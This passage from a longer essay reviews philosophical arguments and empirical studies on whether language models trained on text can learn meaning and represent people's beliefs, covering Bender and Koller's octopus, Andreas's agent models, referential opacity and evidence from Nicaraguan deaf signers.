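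Even the failure to pick out the dog may be avoidable. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that simple linear transformations can map a language model's vectors onto those of a separately trained vision model well enough to find visual concepts from words. This would answer Bender and Koller only if researchers could find the transformation without labelled pictures, because the labels would supply the connection between words and pictures that Bender and Koller deliberately leave out.

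### Children, unit tests and labels

Bender and Koller cite evidence that children do not learn a language just by hearing it, which counts against one reason some people expect models to learn meaning from text. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television.

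On this evidence, joint attention matters more, where a child and a caregiver attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers more often named whatever the child was already attending to. At 18 to 20 months, toddlers learned a new label from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. How much babies followed an adult's gaze while vocalising at 10 or 11 months predicted how many words they understood seven or eight months later.

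These findings are about human infants, who hear far less language than a model reads, and a very different learner might manage without joint attention. They also count against the idea that adding pictures would solve the problem, because the infants who learned nothing from television had pictures but no person to interact with. The evidence is therefore more relevant to learning about beliefs than to learning about objects such as coconuts. A child who follows an adult's gaze is keeping track of another person's view of the scene before she can talk about it. A text-only model has no such practice, although language later seems to teach children a good deal about belief as well.

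Bender and Koller also concede that some text contains more than form. Collections of Java code include unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They agree that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

It isn't clear why it would need that equipment. Suppose a unit test says that adding 3 and 5 should give 8. A model in training has to predict the "8" like any other token, and it will do better across many such tests if it computes the sum, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. Stories can pair a belief with the action it leads to, much as a unit test pairs an input with an output. An example is "She thought the keys were in the drawer, so she looked there first." How much a learner can get from assertions of this kind is partly a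 mathematical question, and there are formal results on it.

Bender and Koller concede more broadly that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from labelled data. Their examples are reading comprehension datasets that mark which answer goes with which passage, or which sentence follows from another, and dialogues annotated with signs of whether the speakers succeeded in communicating. Their argument therefore applies to pre-training but not obviously to post-training. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, point out that tuning on human preferences adds a signal about communicative success that raw text doesn't contain.

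### Would the octopus be found out?

The octopus story combines the claim that O's replies will eventually expose him with the claim that he doesn't know what the messages mean, however good his replies are. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael (2020) quotes online discussions in which Bender and Koller each stressed a different claim. Koller agreed that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had only seen form. Bender wrote that the point was what was missing from O's input, not really whether he could fool A.

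The argument for the first claim is that people constantly form new communicative intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner can find a rule instead of memorising, as people do when they learn a short procedure for addition that covers every possible sum. To show that O must fail, Bender and Koller would need to show that no procedure he could learn from the messages covers the new cases.

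Bender and Koller used GPT-2 in place of the octopus and had it continue a passage in which a man called Robinson, chased by a bear, asks a survivalist what to do with his sticks. In one continuation, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, he should place the sticks over his head, and his heart will stop. A third begins with the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". GPT-2 also failed in all five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals", giving seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only as a language model.

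The prediction about arithmetic failed within months. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, and that it got the sums right. With some coaxing, it also gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael thinks the need for coaxing partly supports Bender and Koller, because a useful partner in conversation wouldn't need it. But he also argues that GPT-2's failures were poor evidence to begin with, because the octopus practises answering as B would, which is also its later task, while GPT-2 learned to continue web pages. A web page that mentions a bear may well not go on to give sound advice.

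Models of 2025 and 2026 can do simple sums and give standard advice about bears without special prompting. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which a model passed the Turing test, which the octopus was supposed to fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, reports that models can often work out what a speaker implies. For example, if someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, a model can infer that the speaker may not think highly of him. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) questions how researchers choose the models on which they base general claims, and mentions Bender and Koller's use of GPT-2.

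Lombardi and Lenci found some evidence on the other side. They ran 200 simulated scenes like the one with the broken window handle, varying what each character knew, and asked a model what the listener would do next. It often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. However, they tested GPT-4o-mini in November 2024, so its errors are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

None of this settles whether text alone is enough, because post-training may account for some of the recent successes. GPT-3's sums are a cleaner counterexample, but a small one. No list of successes could completely refute the first claim, which, as Michael notes, is only that there is some unspecified test a form-only system would fail. Still, the three examples Bender and Koller chose to make the claim plausible (the catapult, the bear and the sum) no longer do so.

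### What remains of the argument

The second claim doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs. *Large language models have learned to use language* quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote in 2025 that models manipulate form "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". So the improvements since GPT-2 have not changed Bender's view.

This brings the argument closer to Searle's, but his applies to any program, whatever it learned from. For Bender and Koller, the problem is the training data, and different data might fix it. One premise of their argument is hard to dispute, namely that a corpus contains the expression e of each pair but not the intent i behind it.

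A learner may still be able to work out writers' intents. Bender and Koller think that doing this from form alone is hopeless without some way to form and test hypotheses about those intents. But people often use observable effects to discover things they can't observe, and a writer's intent affects the words that follow. A learner that guesses what a writer intends can test the guess against the next sentence, which is roughly what happens when training adjusts a model after a bad prediction.

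There are limits to this, and Cheng and Cotterell describe one precisely. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H, and divide a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means into two parts:

H(meaning | utterance) = H(meaning | utterance, context) + I(meaning; context | utterance)

The first term on the right, which they assume is usually small, is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the words. The larger the sum, the less often any system that has only the words can be right. If an utterance leaves three intents equally likely, no such system can choose correctly more than a third of the time, however much text it was trained on.

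People face the same limit. A stranger who finds a note saying "It's in the usual place" can't tell where to look either. But text can also describe the context it came from. The keys story includes what Anna did and when she was out, which is what a reader needs to work out her belief.

The octopus clearly lacks a connection to coconuts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the thought experiment is most forceful if a representation can be about the world only through causal or informational relations to it. Even on that assumption, the octopus is more directly connected to B's beliefs than to coconuts, because coconuts affect the messages on the cable only through A or B, while every message B sends is partly an effect of what B believes.

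Suppose A writes that she has moved the fresh water from the cave to the beach. O reads the message, but a fault further along the cable keeps it from reaching B. The next day, B writes about walking to the cave for water. To predict this, O has to consider what B could have known rather than what O knows himself. He needn't have seen water, a cave or a beach. He might manage it with a crude rule about which messages arrived, but it is the same kind of problem as the keys story, and it arises from the messages alone.

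### Andreas: predicting text by inferring its author

Andreas (2022) turns this idea into a reply in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People's beliefs and desires affect what they write, so a model that could work out what a document's author believes and wants could better predict how the document continues. Training on prediction therefore rewards inferring authors' states of mind, even though the model is never shown them.

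Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced a text, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, the way a person's state of mind affects what she says.

In Andreas's account of how a corpus is produced, an agent with beliefs B and desires D forms a communicative intention I that fits them, then produces an utterance U to carry it out. The corpus contains only the utterances. Bender and Koller's learner faces the same gap between i and e, but Andreas expects a model to fill it with hidden variables that play the roles of B, D and I. He gives the example of a text whose writer begins by claiming to have evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with that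 belief would think.

Andreas tests the idea on a small artificial encyclopedia built from two sets of propositions, 𝒜 and ℬ. A-type authors believe everything in 𝒜, B-type authors believe everything in ℬ, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each type writes about a third of the articles, and each article lists ten propositions drawn at random from what its author believes. Andreas trains a small recurrent neural network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

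A rough calculation shows why inferring the author improves prediction. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and have no propositions in common. At the start of an article, the next proposition is equally likely to come from 𝒜 or ℬ. Now suppose that the first five all come from 𝒜. An A-type author always produces such a run, whereas an O-type author does so only once in 32 articles. The odds that the author is A-type are therefore 32 to 1, and the chance that the next proposition comes from ℬ has fallen from one half to 1 in 66. A model that ignored the author would still put that chance at one half.

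The trained network learned to distinguish the types of author. Of the articles it generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author, and the other 36 percent only with an O-type author. Andreas also trained a simple linear classifier to identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, and it was right for 98 percent of articles it hadn't seen. On the same assumptions as before, and if each token is one proposition, no method could do better than about 98 percent, because one O-type article in 16 begins with five propositions from a single set. The network's state therefore seems to have kept nearly all the information in the text about its author's type.

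That result supports the first claim. To test the second, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89 percent of the time and O-type text otherwise, although nobody had trained it to respond to such a setting.

Andreas does not conclude that the network itself believes 𝒜, or anything else. Its articles contradict one another, so it has no settled view of its small world and no communicative intent of its own. It can only be put into a state in which it writes like someone who has a view. He extends this to language models trained on text by many people, where any beliefs belong to the authors that the model represents.

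### Evidence from larger models, and its limits

Andreas then looks for the same pattern in earlier research on real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it predicted the ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

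Belinda Li and colleagues studied models that processed text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. Linear classifiers could predict an object's condition from the models' internal states with up to 97 percent accuracy, even when the text only implied it. When the researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark the beaker as empty, the model stopped producing instructions to pour it out.

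For desires, Andreas uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. The model he discusses gave true answers about 38 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

The beaker study is the one Andreas presents as evidence about belief, but it can't separate belief from fact. If someone empties the beaker in the text, the beaker is empty and anyone following the procedure thinks so. The same internal state could represent either. One of his informal examples is closer to the keys story. He gave GPT-3 a passage in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicts they will fall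 at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. The model therefore kept Pat's false belief separate from the truth. But this is only one pair of examples, and it came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on instructions.

Andreas acknowledges that these studies, all in English, reveal only narrow slices of agents' states that are useful for particular tasks, and no general representation of beliefs or desires. Models in 2022 had trouble with negation and with tracking which objects a text had introduced, and he accepts that a purely syntactic model might yet explain the beaker results. Some text has no communicative intention behind it or comes from automated processes. He also warns that learning hidden variables without supervision is difficult and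 often produces the wrong ones, so a model may fail to infer authors' beliefs even when training rewards it for doing so.

### Belief or style?

In the toy encyclopedia, an author's beliefs are just a list of things the author might write. Suppose 𝒜 and ℬ were lists of favourite phrases instead, so that one type of author opens with "Dear all" and says "whilst", another opens with "Hi folks" and says "gonna", and the rest do both. The corpus statistics and the trained network could be exactly the same. Andreas calls the network's hidden variable a representation of belief because he has described the authors as believers, but nothing in the experiment could show that it represents belief rather than style.

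In a footnote, Andreas suggests a better criterion, under which a belief is a component of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. His A-type authors never observe anything, so the toy variable doesn't meet his own criterion for belief. A style wouldn't meet it either, since Anna's style doesn't change when Ben moves her keys.

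A researcher could test this by writing the keys story in several voices and letting Anna watch Ben through the window in half of the versions. A variable that represents her belief should change with what she sees and stay the same across voices, while a variable for style should do the opposite. The researcher could also vary what Anna wants. If she needs the keys, her belief that they are in the drawer should lead a model to predict that she goes to the drawer. If she wants to keep Ben away from them, the same belief should lead it to predict that she distracts him when he reaches for the drawer. Altering the belief variable inside the model should then change both predictions at once, a pattern that a habit of writing "drawer" after "thinks" would not produce.

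Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used some controls of this kind to test whether models represent what a sender wants. In each message, the sender shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. The messages ended with identical words, but an earlier clause indicated whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. Kwon trained a classifier on a model's internal states for seven ways of phrasing these clauses and tested it on an eighth. It was always right, whereas a classifier that used only the words was right 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was 99 percent for two models that had only been pre-trained, so this ability didn't come from post-training.

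Kwon also tried messages that left the wish unstated. One sender said the object was a birthday present for her mother, and another said it was going into a portfolio. The classifier's accuracy was between 87 and 95 percent across six models, compared with 65 percent for the words alone. Since messages about a birthday present are also warmer, Kwon trained the classifier on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy was then between 63 and 83 percent. The models' states therefore carried some information about the wish beyond the warmth of the message, though less than the first results suggest.

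This supports the claim that models represent something about people, and not only about phrasing, better than the toy encyclopedia does. But Kwon, an independent researcher, studied a choice between two wishes, and a wish can't be false the way a belief can. None of these messages required a model to distinguish what a person believes from what is true.

Inferring an author's beliefs would not be enough for that either. Anna is a character in the keys story, not its author. The storyteller knows that the keys are in the bag, so a model that had inferred only the storyteller's beliefs about the keys would predict "bag". To predict "drawer", it has to represent what the storyteller thinks Anna believes. Andreas's first claim covers agents who appear in a text as well as those who write it, but his encyclopedia has no characters, only authors who list what they believe.

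## Belief reports as a test of what text can teach

Suppose Anna finds her keys missing from the drawer and decides that whoever moved them is thoughtless. She has no idea that it was Ben, and may even complain to him about the culprit. "Anna thinks Ben is thoughtless" is false, even though Ben is the person who moved the keys.

Philosophers call this feature of belief reports referential opacity. In most sentences, two names or descriptions of the same thing are interchangeable. If Ben is tall, the person who moved the keys is tall. After "Anna thinks", the same swap can turn a true sentence into a false one. The standard example comes from the Superman comics, in which the reporter Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She believes that Superman is a hero, but not that Clark Kent is.

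A system that attributes beliefs has to handle opacity because people act on how they think of things. When Lois is in danger, she shouts for Superman and ignores Clark Kent at the next desk. A model that treated the two names as interchangeable would get her behaviour wrong, although it might still do well on the original keys story, where nothing important has two names. The system also needs to recognise when a speaker reports a belief in his own terms rather than the believer's, as when Ben tells a friend, "Anna thinks I'm thoughtless, but she doesn't know it was me."

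### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might teach a learner something about what Java code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a system could in principle learn from assertions like those in unit tests. Ordinary language contains assertions too. Someone who reads "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", and trusts the writer, learns that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

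Merrill and colleagues treat a language as a set of strings in which each expression e has a value in each context κ. The context is the text before and after the expression, and they write the value as ⟦e | κ⟧. In a language of sums, for instance, "2+6" has the value 8 when "+4" follows it. The learner can consult an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

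A(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Real readers are worse off, because they see only the assertions somebody happened to write. But the oracle reveals only whether values are the same, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that text may carry other kinds of information.

The learner's task is to emulate the language's meanings, and it does so with two programs. The first, μ, takes an expression, consults the oracle as often as it needs to and produces a representation, μ(e). The second, δ, compares two representations and decides whether the expressions have the same value in a given context, without consulting the oracle. Emulation succeeds if δ is right for every context and every pair of expressions that make sense in it:

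⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. The language of sums is strongly transparent, but Python isn't, because "x" has the value 2 in a program that begins "x = 2" and may have another value elsewhere.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a single procedure can emulate every strongly transparent language. The procedure goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the oracle to check whether each one has the same value as the target expression. The first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so the procedure represents both by the position of "8" in the list. The search always ends, because the list eventually reaches the target expression. δ then only has to check whether two positions are equal. Strong transparency guarantees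 that expressions with the same value in one context have the same value in all the others.

They also construct a class of languages that no procedure can emulate. Each language consists of short Python programs that contain a number n and a function, leq(), which checks whether n is smaller than a number m. All the programs in a language share the same m, which the learner doesn't know. In one of the languages m is infinite, so leq() always has the same value as "True".

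Suppose the learner asks the oracle about programs in this language with n up to 1,000. The oracle confirms each time that leq() and "True" have the same value, and the learner settles on its representations. If m had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and settled on the same representations, but leq() would be false in the program where n is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, it will fail for some finite m.

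This result depends on a very strict standard, under which emulation fails if δ makes a single mistake, however large the numbers involved. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out what it needs to know about m in about twenty questions, by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. The result also concerns a learner that must handle every language in the class. Merrill and colleagues point out that a learner who already knows m can emulate the language easily, and they compare m to a cryptographic key. They don't claim to prove anything about natural languages, though they expect these to be, if anything, harder to learn than code.

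An appendix to their paper considers a corpus by many authors with different beliefs, where the learner can ask an oracle only whether at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value. Suppose there are two authors, and the sentences are "Pigs can fly", which nobody believes, and "The keys are in the drawer". If neither author believes that the keys are in the drawer, both would call both sentences false. If one of them does believe it, the other would still call both sentences false, so the oracle gives the same answer although the authors' beliefs are different. In this setting, even unlimited questions would leave some meanings undetermined, because the oracle pools the authors. A learner that could tell which assertions came from the same sort of author, as Andreas's small network did, would have more information.

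### Why "believes" breaks transparency

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) connect this framework to the Lois Lane example. They call a context opaque if swapping two expressions that have the same value on their own can change the truth conditions of the sentence. They prove that no compositional language with opaque contexts is strongly transparent. A language is compositional if the value of a sentence depends only on the values of its parts and how they combine.

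The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that English is both compositional and strongly transparent. Each sentence about Lois divides into "Lois Lane believes", a name, and "is a hero".

1. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same value on their own, because they refer to the same man.
2. By strong transparency, each name keeps that value between "Lois Lane believes" and "is a hero", so the names have the same value there too.
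3. Also by strong transparency, "Lois Lane believes" and "is a hero" have the same values whichever name stands between them.
4. The two sentences therefore consist of parts with the same values in the same arrangement. By compositionality, they have the same truth conditions.

But they don't, since Lois believes one thing and not the other. A compositional English therefore can't be strongly transparent.

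One could reject the first step and hold that the two names differ in meaning even on their own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this option, but they follow a standard semantics textbook in assuming that a name ordinarily stands for its bearer and that certain words, such as "believes", switch it to a finer kind of meaning.

Belief reports may still be learnable from text. Merrill and colleagues showed that strong transparency is enough for emulation, but not that emulation requires it. None of their Python languages is strongly transparent, yet a learner who knows m can emulate any one of them. Wu and colleagues add that a learner could master some finite languages that lack strong transparency by listing the values. Assertions are therefore not guaranteed to be enough for an opaque language, but they may be. The comics contain many sentences such as "Lois had no idea that Clark was Superman",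 from which a reader could learn when the swap fails.

### Experiments on small models

Wu and colleagues also tested whether language models could learn as much as the theorem allows. They built an artificial language from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not), and generated 819.2 million training sequences of the form a=b, where a and b were different formulas with the same truth value. No sequence equated a formula with T or F alone. They trained two models from scratch on these sequences. One predicted the next symbol, like GPT-2 (an autoregressive model), and the other filled in missing symbols, like RoBERTa (a masked model).

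Wu and colleagues then froze the models and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on their internal states to decide whether two new formulas had the same truth value. With the autoregressive model, the probe was right 98.8 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for an untrained network of the same design. With the masked model, the probe did no better than chance. But when they had the masked model fill in the truth value directly, the model was right 95.4 percent of the time, so it could compute something the probe had not detected.

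The experiment directly answers Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model can do even a simple sum. These models learned to evaluate formulas from other formulas alone. But they needed unusually helpful data, in which every a=b was accompanied by b=a, a=a and b=b. When Wu and colleagues left these additions out, the probe's accuracy on the autoregressive model fell to 50.5 percent. People rarely follow a sentence like "Corgis are the cutest dogs" with "Corgis are Corgis", the ordinary-language equivalent of a=a.

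Next, the researchers changed the language so that values depended on context. They made (¬T) reverse the meaning of every T in the formula beside it, and (¬F) do the same to every F. For example, ((¬T) ∨ T) is true in the original language but false in the altered one, where the second T means "false". The grammar was the same, but the simple probe's accuracy on the autoregressive model fell from 98.8 to 79.9 percent. The masked model was at chance on every test. Context dependence made the language harder to learn, but the autoregressive model still learned much of it. This kind of context dependence is much simpler than opacity. A reader can tell whether a T has changed its meaning from the symbols near it, but whether "Ben" can replace "the person who moved the keys" depends on what Anna has found out.

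Wu and colleagues studied opacity itself in the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT. They wrote pairs of English sentences that differed only in whether they used a name or a description. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, because she might not know that Gagarin went to space. They used only facts that the models could supply.

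A probe classified these simple pairs perfectly, but it could have done so just by detecting verbs such as "wants". The researchers therefore joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording in only one of them. Every sentence now contained both kinds of verb, so the probe had to identify which one governed the change. Its accuracy fell to 50.4 percent for GPT-2 and 51.0 percent for BERT. With GPT-2, it classified 85.3 percent of the equivalent pairs correctly but only 15.5 percent of the others, so it mostly treated the two descriptions as interchangeable. Further training on up to 10,000 labelled examples didn't help. With more examples, both models reached nearly 100 percent, though Wu and colleagues warn that they may have learned another shortcut.

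These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The sentences also tested belief only indirectly. The seven verbs that created opacity were "wants", "intends", "hopes", "begs", "preferred", "suggested" and "dislikes", and no sentence came with a story about what the person knew. Wu and colleagues concede that untrained people would probably call many of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent.

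### Belief, knowledge and fact

Later studies have paid more attention to how belief differs from knowledge. "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" can be true even if the keys are elsewhere, but replacing "thinks" with "knows" would then make the sentence false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued in *Belief in the Machine* that researchers had neglected such basic distinctions between fact, belief and knowledge in favour of more complex questions about theory of mind.

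Their benchmark, KaBLE, contains 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but X is false in half of the 1,000 items. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the team's 2025 journal article, reports results for 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 percent less likely.

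The models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. When the statement began "Mary believes that", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent if the belief was false, compared with 15.5 percent for older models. Neither Mary's belief nor the user's has to be true, so models that handle Mary's correctly but fail with the user's can probably distinguish belief from fact. Nature Asia reports that the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

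In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten open-weight models, none of them among the leading commercial systems. They replaced "believe" with other expressions, 18 in all. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "am certain", the gap was 49 points, but with "seriously doubt", models did 14 points better on false claims.

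The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43 percent of a sample of responses, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. Responses that did this with false claims were right about the belief only 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the other responses. When Nguyen and Salim instructed the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent for expressions such as "believe" and "think". Requiring the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2 percent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm a belief but often answer whether the claim is true instead.

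The instruction didn't remove all the errors, and some answers counted as errors are debatable. The largest gap, 50 points, was for "I vaguely remember that X". Many philosophers hold that people can remember only what happened, just as they can know only what is true. If this is right, a model that answers "no" when X is false has some justification. But this can't explain the gap for "am certain", since people are often certain of things that are false.

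Correct answers on this task are weak evidence, because the question repeats the statement almost word for word and a system could find the answer by matching strings. Mary's belief is almost as easy to find this way as the user's, because the text states it. The keys story requires more, because the model has to infer Anna's belief from what she saw.

### Inside the model

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used stories that a model can't solve by copying. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers varied the order of events, so a model that repeated the last colour would fail half the time. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or were unreliable, but three with about 7 billion gave the right colour in either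 order.

They then looked for the parts of the computation responsible, mainly in models that had only been pre-trained. In a typical experiment, they ran a model on a story in which a character believed a cup was red, copied a small part of the model's internal state into a run where the character believed it was blue, and checked whether the answer changed to red. They found a "slot" that held the colour, whether the story stated the belief or the model had to infer it from what the character saw. But changing the slot altered answers about the cup's real colour just as much as answers about the belief. The distinction between belief and reality depended on a separate mechanism, a "router" that selects which colour to report when the model reaches the question.

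This is better evidence than a test score because it rules out the possibility that the model merely associates "thinks" with a certain colour. It also loosely resembles the switch that Wu and colleagues take "believes" to trigger, since the same words contribute differently depending on the frame around them. However, every object in these stories has only one name, so a model could keep Anna's view of the cup separate from the facts and still go wrong when she knows the same cup under two descriptions. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the mechanism amounts to belief.

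### Reasoning about speakers or recalling a rule

Training text includes textbooks on the logic of belief, so a model may have learned what the textbooks say instead of how to work out what people believe. Research on a related puzzle shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something implies that you believe it, so the second half contradicts what the speaker implied in the first.

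Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, put sentences of this kind to 12 recent models. With few exceptions, the models rated them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. The oddness goes away when the speaker isn't asserting anything, and the models' ratings reflected this. For example, a pupil makes sense if she reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that". With reasoning switched on, this context raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by 53 points on average, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

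Although these results look like a grasp of how assertion is connected to belief, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They asked the models two questions that should have matching answers: what a speaker in a given state of mind would say, and what state of mind a speaker must be in to have said a given thing. One speaker had evidence that something was true but believed it was false. When asked what she would say, the models answered that she would simply deny it. When asked who might utter Moore's sentence, they included her anyway. Two of the four model families also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning on the earlier task.

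The mismatch is suggestive but not decisive, since people who use a language well can also give inconsistent accounts of how they use it. But it is a good reason to distrust any test of opacity that uses Lois Lane, whose beliefs about Clark Kent appear in many philosophy texts. A better test would use new characters, such as Anna and the person who moved her keys. An experimenter could vary whether Anna finds out that it was Ben, then ask the model whom she will complain to and about whom. If she doesn't know, she may well complain to Ben about whoever moved the keys, but if she does, she will complain to him about himself. A model that had only memorised the rule "don't swap names after 'thinks'" could not tell these versions apart.

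### Whose content the tests measure

Failing such a test would be strong evidence against the claim that a model attributes beliefs. If the model's predictions about Anna never depended on whether she knew that Ben had moved the keys, it would be representing Ben and the keys but not what she believes about them. Better referential grounding wouldn't fix this, because "Ben" and "the person who moved the keys" are already connected to the same man.

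Passing the test would show that the model had mastered the logic of belief reports, but a critic could still maintain that its states have only the content people read into them. The procedure that emulates sums illustrates this objection. It represents "2+6" and "4+4" by the same position in a list of strings, which is all it needs to answer every question about whether two sums are equal. Nothing in the procedure connects that position to the number eight, and Searle's man could carry it out without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists in picking out things in the world, a system without grounding cannot understand it in a direct sense. They ask only whether such a system could reproduce the relations between meanings. A philosopher who thinks the meaning of "believes" largely consists in such relations will regard success as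 much stronger evidence than Searle would.

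## Learning about belief from language: deaf signers and language models

An adult can teach a child the word "coconut" by pointing at one, but can't teach "belief" this way because nobody can point at a belief. When Anna comes home and reaches into the drawer, an observer sees the movement and infers her belief about the keys to explain it. This is why the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars compared words such as "believes" to the theoretical terms of a science.

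Some psychologists think that language helps children learn to infer what others believe. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, call this the language exposure hypothesis. Children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", and they talk with people who have different information. They also hear sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home. A child who masters such sentences has a way to state what someone wrongly believes.

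If the hypothesis is right, perceptual contact may matter less for understanding "believes" than for understanding "coconut". Someone who has only read about coconuts has missed seeing and feeling them, but nobody can see a belief, and text can report much of what an observer would use to infer one, such as where Anna was when Ben moved the keys. A critic can reply that these reports help only a reader who already understands words like "keys" and "moved", so the grounding problem still applies to the other words in the story. People also have beliefs of their own and know what it is like to find out that they were wrong. Deaf adults who have had plenty of this experience but little or no language provide some evidence of how much it contributes to understanding others' beliefs.

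### Signers in Nicaragua

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a growing centre for special education in Managua brought together deaf children who shared no sign language. They created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, and later pupils learned it from them and developed it further.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested eight signers from the first cohort and ten from the second in 2001, and again in 2003. They recorded how often the signers used signs for mental states and gave them a picture-based false-belief test. As Scientific American describes it, the pictures showed two boys storing a toy under a bed. One boy left the room and the other moved the toy. The signers then chose whether the story ended with the returning boy looking under the bed or in the new place.

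Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the test. Signers whose language developed between 2001 and 2003 also became better at reasoning about false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning a language drives the development of this ability beyond the effect of social experience.

The second round of testing compared the same people over time, so a lasting difference between the cohorts, such as schooling, could not explain why individuals did better in 2003. But there were only 18 signers, and they were not randomly assigned to learn more language. Those who learned new signs had probably also spent more time with other signers, which might have helped in other ways.

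The first cohort's difficulty was also quite specific. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* reports that signers from both cohorts switched easily between characters' perspectives when telling stories, and that the two cohorts represented equally many perspectives. Telling a story from several points of view evidently doesn't require much skill with false beliefs. A language model may likewise be able to write in many voices without much of that skill.

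### A lifetime of watching people

Some deaf adults in Nicaragua have never learned an established language, spoken or signed. They communicate with their hearing families through gestures they invented, called homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four of these homesigners, aged 26 to 35, who had ordinary social lives but almost no schooling.

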